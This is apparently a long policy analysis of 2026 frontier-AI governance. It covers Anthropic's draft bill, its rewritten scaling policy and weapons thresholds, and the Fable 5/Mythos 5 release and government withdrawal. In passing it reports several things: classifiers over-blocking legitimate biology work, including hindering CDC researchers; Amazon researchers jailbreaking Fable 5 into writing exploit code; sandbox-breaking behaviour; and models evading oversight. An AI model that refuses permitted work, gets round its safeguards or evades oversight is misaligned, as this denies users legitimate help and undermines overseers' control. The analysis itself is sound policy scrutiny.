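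Under Anthropic's draft, neither the Commerce Department nor any other federal agency could halt a model on its own authority. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

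Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. In June 2026, the government had used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw models, without first having to convince a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock as adding that limits on these powers might make sense if a president could abuse them against a company he disliked.

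A judge's approval would protect companies against political pressure, but the requirement that danger be "imminent" is a separate obstacle, because a test can show that a model would help an attacker without showing that anyone is planning an attack. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described a broader aim of letting Commerce ask a court to block models with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards. He also said the company would revise the draft to leave states a clearer role, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

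A narrower bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would deal only with incident reports. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that companies would have seven days to notify Commerce of certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight. Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform Congress about the most serious threats.

The White House has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, so a company that breached it by releasing a dangerous model would face no penalty under the accord. It also does not replace the reporting duties in California or Europe.

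In November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep any rule stronger than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, so Trahan had less need for Republican votes in the House, though Trump could still veto a bill. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

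## 2026: rewritten company policies and who decides

The state laws require a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but the developer can rewrite that framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first, version 3.0, ended the company's promise to hold back any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards.

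### The end of the pause promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels." If those measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to wait, whatever its competitors were doing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has two lists of measures. The first contains those Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do. The second contains more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

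Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then wait until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

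A model is "highly capable" if it can automate or dramatically speed up research, and for now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. A model could help novices build biological weapons without meeting this definition, so a biological finding alone does not trigger either promise to delay.

### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

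Anthropic also said that setting thresholds had not persuaded others to act. Its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The large laboratory trial it had supported did not settle the question. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

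The last reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet its own future standards. Its old policy left the protections above ASL-3 mostly undefined, but they would probably have had to stop attackers working for governments. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

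These reasons are stronger for some dangers than for others. Uncertain test results made it hard to convince governments, but they did not stop Anthropic from protecting its own models, because its 2024 rule required it to add safeguards when in doubt. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. The argument that one company cannot do enough applies mainly to well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic kept its commitment to apply ASL-3 to models that could help novices.

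The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back. Anthropic says the old policy forced it to develop better safeguards, because it couldn't launch models without them. The company dropped that condition before it had faced a long delay. Every developer can also argue that pausing alone would only help its rivals, and no developer will pause if they all accept that argument.

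Some critics hold Anthropic partly responsible for the competition it cites. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish technology news site Techkoll, describes a November statement from the Future of Life Institute that condemns Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, claims that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that such AI is the company's competitive advantage.

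In April, Anthropic published version 3.1 of the policy, which states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The policy now adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations its promises do not cover. Anthropic said this stated more clearly what version 3.0 had already allowed.

That is true, but any company is free to pause its own work. Under the old policy, an employee could have shown that a release broke the rules by pointing to a missing safeguard. It would be very hard to show, under the new policy, that managers had not considered a pause strongly enough.

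### What CB-1 and CB-2 require

The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-1 and CB-2. Unlike the 2024 threshold, neither covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

Like the 2024 threshold, CB-1 covers models that give people with a basic technical background significant help with a weapon that has serious potential to cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for such models. The Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lists this promise among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do.

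CB-2 concerns novel weapons. If a model reaches it, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of requests. It also promises to identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen, recommend how governments could detect and respond to them, and share this with policymakers. That could be useful disclosure, because officials would receive details too dangerous to publish.

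For CB-2, Anthropic recommends more to the industry than it commits to doing itself. It thinks developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get reliable help by jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights. This would probably require security close to the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation for CB-1 continuously, but makes no such prediction for CB-2.

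Version 3.0 also left out two older rules that mattered for doubtful findings, and both are still missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One committed Anthropic to notifying a US government body about models that need more than ASL-2 protection. The other, from 2024, required a precautionary approach when results were doubtful. Anthropic says it has taken such an approach in these cases, but its policy no longer requires it.

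### Did the new wording raise the bar?

On 26 May, version 3.3 changed the definition of CB-2. Version 3.4 followed in July, and its list of changes does not mention CB-2. The table compares the original wording with the wording in version 3.4.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Standing in for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier | Harder to reach |
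| Part of the work | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | The whole process, from design to use, as relevant | Probably harder to reach |
| People using it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes | Unclear, because a stronger team needs less from the model |
| Possible harm | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
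| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to reach than with a newer baseline |

In the new wording, the team must be able to use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number.

The new threshold leaves out some models that the old one could have covered and includes some that it did not. For example, a model might halve the time an expert team needs to develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19, while the team still has to recruit a leading specialist. That could easily count as significant help under version 3.0, but it falls below the new threshold because the model does not replace the specialist. Another model might replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. It would reach the new threshold,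 although it would have fallen below the old one.

In *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's explanation from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. Anthropic said the new wording clarified what it had always intended, and believed its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the threshold would still work under the new definition.

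That is plausible for most of the earlier arguments. In February, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift with novel weapons, and a model that gives them no uplift cannot replace their specialist. The argument is weaker for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, which the old definition did not cover.

But a future model could fall below the new threshold and still meet the old one, because it could give significant help without replacing anyone. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, objects that the new definition considers only whether a model replaces scarce expertise and ignores other ways it could contribute. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic itself decided the change was a clarification, and that a regulator or outside reviewer might disagree.

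The new wording is better in one way, because biologists can debate whether a team would still need a particular kind of specialist, whereas "significantly help" could mean almost anything. But the change is more than a clarification. It lowers the bar for harm but raises it for the result that tests are most likely to produce, that a model gives experts a lot of help with part of the work. Without the 2024 rule on doubtful results, Anthropic also has less need to act on such a finding.

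### OpenAI's thresholds and its rival clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model is High if it could help novices create a known threat, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

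OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter than Anthropic's for CB-2. OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and it committed to halting development until it had specified those safeguards.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

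Both companies' policies therefore allow for the possibility that a less careful rival will make restraint pointless. OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception for when a rival does this, while Anthropic removed its rule before any rival had created the situation it feared. OpenAI's approach gives outsiders a definite event to look for and an announcement to check. But "more protective than the rival" can still be a low standard, especially if the rival has published a model's weights without meaningful safeguards.

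In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, so the 2025 rules may no longer apply in full. The rewrite matters especially for this clause, because open-weight models have come closer to the best closed models since OpenAI wrote it.

Other large developers set different conditions in their 2025 policies. Google DeepMind required a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

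Meta promised not to release a model whose remaining risk was high and to stop developing one whose risk was critical. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model could fall below that level if a rival had a similar one.

xAI set a numerical limit, under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. On SecureBio's BioTIER questions in July 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 did not refuse about 6 in 20. The two figures are not directly comparable, because xAI chose its own restricted requests, but the gap shows how much such a limit depends on the questions.

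### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

In place of the old promise, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for improving its protections. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it missed it.

One goal directly concerned the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted its own methods for finding jailbreaks to match or beat the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September.

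This suggests that a public goal can lead to useful work even without a penalty for missing it. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result. The goal also did not determine whether the company could release a model in the meantime.

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models and safeguards together. In each report, the company must explain how high the remaining risk is and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The comparisons that OpenAI and Meta used to defend their open-weight models could obscure such a risk.

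The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had fewer specific protections against novel weapons, the danger it rated higher. Its main measure against them at that point was to keep monitoring what its models could do, though it noted that classifiers could also help.

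Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a smaller improvement, readers may have to rely on the system card until the next Risk Report.

### Who makes the decision

The two companies both leave the final decision to management. The table follows an assessment through each company's process.

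| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | Staff report on the model's abilities and safeguards |
| Who advises | Other staff and usually outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone they designate |
| What the board sees | The report, the decision and the staff's feedback, after approval | Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and request information |
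| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports; the policy gives no general veto | The board can reverse a decision |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what a model needs, and management can accept or reject the recommendation. The board has broad power to reverse decisions, but it can do so before a launch only if it hears about the problem in time.

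Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee of the company, proposes changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives reports of possible violations. One person who understands the whole policy can act quickly and consistently. But if the officer misreads a rule, the complaint may go to the same person who wrote and applied it.

Anthropic's board now has a weaker guarantee of hearing about a decision early. Under the October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the officer had to explain certain release decisions to the board and the Trust before going ahead. Version 3.4 requires them to share their decision promptly *after* approving a Risk Report, and it sets out no separate step for informing the board before a release that falls between reports. The Trust must receive regular briefings on tests and safeguards, so it may still learn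 of a finding beforehand.

An important exception applies if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report, and the company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A stronger check makes sense here because the argument that a release adds little risk is convenient for management and easy to repeat.

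Internal review has also become less formal. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to seek comprehensive feedback from its staff but does not specify that separate reviewers must provide it.

### Outside review

Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports regularly, but calls this an experiment. A full review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. As with the promises to delay, a biological finding alone does not trigger a full review.

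The Trust can fill this gap by requesting an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, which Anthropic must then carry out. It has had this power since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult it. If the Trust doubted a conclusion about CB-2, it could have biologists examine the full evidence. The review could be private, though, so the public might not learn what they found.

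Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisations should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. In a full review, Anthropic may redact only what it needs to for legal reasons. Since July, it has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as every section goes to at least one of them.

They must assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any hide the basis of a disagreement. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. OpenAI gave METR considerably less freedom to publish.

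One early review suggests that this freedom is real. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that Anthropic's February report does not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR did not assess the biology sections. SecureBio, which has also reviewed a Risk Report, is better placed to do that.

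A critical review cannot block a release. It may also come too late to influence one, since reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants the review to take place before the board's and may require this in future.

Compulsory review may already be close. In November 2026, Techkoll, citing the research administration organisation CASRAI, reported a change in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The wording had gone from the company "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold to it "has met" it. If this is right, and Anthropic heavily redacts its next Risk Report covering such a model, the document will need a full outside review. That review would include the biology sections, even though a different danger had triggered it. Meeting the threshold would also make Anthropic's promises to delay relevant, but only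 if it was clearly ahead of its rivals or they all had strong protections.

### Staff who think the policy has been broken

Employees are the most likely to notice a problem before a release. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose from at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

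Anthropic must promptly investigate reports of a breach, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejected. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and may also tell the public. The company released an expanded version of these rules internally in February and published it in March. The new version added ways to report a breach and let employees ask informally whether something might be one.

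The policy forbids retaliation against people who report. It also bars contract terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This goes further than SB 53, which covers reports to the authorities but not to the press. But an employee could still face legal trouble for revealing confidential information. Where the law did not apply, they would have to rely on Anthropic to keep its promise not to retaliate.

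There is little public evidence about how well the channel works. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish how many reports it receives or what it does about them. Dario Amodei listened when the safety team raised an alarm about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that is weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle an anonymous complaint.

After reviewing its own work, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had fallen short of its policy in four ways during the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that all four shortcomings posed minimal risk. It then relaxed two of the requirements it had missed, allowing more time between tests and dropping a fixed safety margin. It argued reasonably that rushed tests were worse, but loosening rules after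 a review can also make future breaches less likely without making the models safer.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also promises a review by an outside organisation about once a year. Like the Illinois audits, the review will cover whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its release decisions were right.

The reporting channel has a similar limit, since it is for breaches of the policy. In 2025, an employee who discovered that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could have reported a clear breach. In 2026, an employee could still report missing ASL-3 protections. But if those protections were in place and the employee thought they were too weak for a model close to CB-2, there might be no breach to report.

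Fewer employees can also now check the full evidence. Under Version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted Risk Reports. Since July, Anthropic has had to share them with at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic made this change because it was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. That is still far more people than sit on a board, but it is now more important that the 200 include biologists who did not work on the report.

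## 2026: two versions of one model and a withdrawal ordered by government

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later, it applied the new definition to its most capable model to date. It decided that the model fell short of the threshold, but it was still worried enough to block almost all biology questions in the version it sold to the public.

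### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released the model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, and therefore the same underlying abilities, but different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers stopped it from answering most questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in their own field.

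At first, those organisations were the members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for companies that defend critical software, and they could use the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic planned to offer life scientists a separate version that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those against hacking. Separating access this way limits the damage if the vetting fails, because someone who lies their way into one programme gets only one kind of dangerous help.

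In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to Glasswing members. It said then that it hoped to offer similar abilities to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and this led to Fable 5.

### How close the model came to CB-2

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had with many earlier models, and so kept its ASL-3 protections. Whether the model had reached CB-2 was harder to judge. A model reaches CB-2 if it substitutes for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to making a catastrophic new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5 does not do this, but calls the conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

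Both statements can be true, because a model can make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed without replacing any of its members. Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold as worded before 26 May, which required only significant help, though with a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise about an imaginary crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against the disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

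Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are too few to be sure. If all six had been equally good, generalist pairs would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, and luck could also have hidden a real advantage for the specialists. The exercise also didn't include specialists working without the model, who would have been the fairest comparison for judging whether the model can replace a specialist.

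Mythos 5 also did well on computer-based tests. In one, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, it predicted the properties of biological sequences better than at least 90% of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test. Anthropic treats such scores as early warnings. A model would need this ability to replace a leading specialist, but it would need other abilities too.

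Most of the evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 came from people who tried to plan attacks with it. Five teams of three drafted plans for a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Red-teamers found that the model was very good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced new ideas. It also tended to accept users' plans, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying flaws in it.

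These weaknesses would best protect the public against attackers who can't spot the model's mistakes. They would protect less against expert teams, which can correct the mistakes, and Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model. Anthropic also expected that better software and prompting could fix some of the faults, such as invented citations, so its judgement could become out of date even if the model didn't change.

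### Why Anthropic added protections anyway

Until June, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. It also thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

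Fable 5 therefore got much the same wider protection that Anthropic promises for CB-2 models, although it had not crossed the threshold. In effect, Anthropic was still following its 2024 rule on doubtful results, which it had dropped from the policy in February. But the policy did not require the wider blocks, so Anthropic could narrow them without breaking a promise.

Blocking users' requests does not stop anyone from stealing the model. Anthropic admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. This gap is serious because the attackers who would gain most from Mythos 5 are also the most capable of stealing it. Anthropic did not believe that such states were making this a priority, or that its model was at greater risk than others on the market. It rated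 the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

### What happens to a blocked request

When a classifier in one of Anthropic's apps detects a question about biology, the app sends it to a less capable Opus model instead of Fable 5 (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user which model replied. Programmers who build their own products on Fable 5 get an error message with a reason, unless they choose to have the request passed on automatically.

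The Opus models have their own classifiers, which block a narrower range of dangerous requests. If a student had asked Fable 5 in June how vaccines work, and someone else had asked it for help with a weapon, it would probably have passed both questions to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 would have answered the student, and its safeguards should have stopped the weapon request.

A mistaken block therefore does little harm to most users, which let Anthropic block far more than if every block meant a refusal. The company reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to another model. But that figure covers users in every field, and a working biologist would have run into the classifiers much more often.

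This system is only as safe as the weaker model. By August, Fable 5 was passing biology questions to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Each time Anthropic upgrades the weaker model, it has to decide again whether the new one is safe for everyone to use with the narrower classifiers.

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days, including those of business customers. This helps it find attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests, which a classifier that checks each request separately might miss.

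### Vetting scientists

On 9 June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to use the model's biology abilities "in the coming weeks." When it released version 5.1 almost three months later, it had set up an access programme with the US government but had not yet opened enrolment. By the time it released version 5.2 in November, organisations could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic said it would give access to vetted users with specific beneficial projects.

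Security companies had used Mythos 5 from the first day, while life scientists had to wait much longer. Anthropic's own staff did not have to wait, and the company reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes further results from its Mythos and Opus models, but acknowledges that its most capable model blocked this kind of work for customers. A developer that restricts a scientific tool for good safety reasons can still become one of the few organisations able to use it.

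OpenAI made a similar split between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, its version for approved life-science organisations. OpenAI relies on each organisation to control which staff use that version. This makes sense for a large laboratory that already controls access to dangerous materials, but it gives less protection against a dishonest employee.

OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 models High for biological and chemical risk, according to Digital Trends. GPT-Rosalind-6's adjusted score on OpenAI's test of biological-risk knowledge was above the company's threshold for high capability, which suggests the same rating for that model and for Astra.

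The two companies seem to have set different limits for ordinary users. Astra answered most of the questions on that test. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in its strongest public model, then loosened the blocks. Its approach is safer if classifiers are hard to get right the first time, but it blocks more legitimate use in the meantime.

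### Version 5.2 and the missing cut-off

Anthropic judged that version 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty," and kept the same biological safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about version 5.2 in November, after more exercises with expert teams. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in his commentary on the model's system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the reports without the model. Their equivalent estimate for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report written with this or any earlier model had scored more than 3 out of 10 for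 feasibility.

These results show that the model saves experts a lot of time. Fifteen eight-hour days come to 120 hours, so if the graders are right and the number of people is the same, the teams worked about seven times as fast. But a state weapons programme has much longer than 16 hours, and CB-2 is about replacing people the programme could not otherwise recruit. The participants also judged their own work, and people are often poor at estimating how long they would have taken without a tool.

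The feasibility scores are more relevant to the threshold, but a 3 is hard to interpret because we don't know how world-leading specialists would score on the same task without AI. The model is far from being able to replace them if they would score 8, but it may already be able to if they would also score 3. Anthropic could find out by having such specialists do the exercise without the model.

Mowshowitz agrees that version 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but he wants to know what result would have shown that it had. He also doubts that these exercises would reveal when a model is about to cross it. Each version does slightly better than the last, and Anthropic can always conclude that the latest improvement was not enough.

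A clear answer would require Anthropic to specify, before the test, what result would show that a model has reached CB-2. For example, the result could be that generalists using the model match leading specialists working without it, in both quality and feasibility, on most parts of the work. Anthropic could repeat the test with several different problems so that the conclusion would not depend on a single lucky team.

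Unless Anthropic publishes a cut-off, outsiders can't tell whether it is applying the same standard to each new model. It is reasonable to object to relying on a fixed number, because tests can become outdated within months, and in 2025 Anthropic's upper cut-off for its planning trial was so high that no result could have reached it. But a company can publish a cut-off and still explain why it gives more weight to other evidence.

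### What the blocks cost

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected to Fable 5's biology restrictions as soon as they learned that an older model would answer some of their questions. Constantin's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) calls the blocking "a running joke" and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

In a more serious case, Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' account of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. The account does not name the Claude model, so Fable 5's wider blocks may not have been the cause.

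Anthropic has exempted some vetted customers from its classifiers since 2025, but an exemption helps scientists in an outbreak only if their agency already has one. Developers could approve public-health agencies in advance, since there are few of them and they are easy to identify.

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier uses to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that, as a result, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to another model. People could now get its help with everyday health questions, schoolwork and some clinical tasks. Fable 5 still passed work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the other model, so most professional biologists could not use it for their research.

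Anthropic defended the original blocks as a way to release the model sooner. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. This is a fair argument for a temporary measure if the company keeps narrowing the blocks after release.

Version 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than version 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If both reductions applied to the same mix of questions, about 9 of every 100 questions that Fable 5 blocked in June would still have been blocked in November.

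Anthropic says the safeguards in version 5.2 are as robust as those in version 5.1. In August, it had said that the retrained classifier still "generally" caught both harmful questions and advanced research that could be misused. These are the company's own judgements, and the drop in blocks cannot confirm them, because blocks would fall whether the classifier got better at recognising harmless questions or started letting dangerous ones through.

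Outsiders could tell the difference by asking Fable the same dangerous and harmless questions before and after each change. SecureBio's BioTIER questions would suit this, and they had already shown in July that Google's and xAI's safeguards could change substantially within weeks.

### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

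The government issued the order because it was worried about hacking. It was responding to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had just announced that the same model could significantly help well-resourced groups with biological weapons, but that announcement did not prompt the order.

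Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. The company gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from other developers. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. This is a fairly good argument about marginal risk, because Anthropic tested the exact behaviour that had caused the alarm. But Anthropic was losing sales, so it had a financial interest in this conclusion, and a bypass that works for a harmless task might lead someone to a more dangerous one.

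On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, according to Anthropic, that they were extremely strong.

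Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before releasing it. The company said it would quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse with them before publishing, and provide staff and computing power for joint testing. Some of this continued work that the company was already doing with federal agencies.

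These promises could matter more for biology than the withdrawal did. State laws do not require a company to tell anyone about a dangerous test result before release, but early access would let officials discover the danger themselves in time to prepare. But the promises are voluntary, so if Anthropic broke them, the government would need another legal power, such as export controls.

After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it would not answer basic biology questions. The order probably did not cause this, since Anthropic had already blocked almost all biology at launch and the new classifier dealt with hacking.

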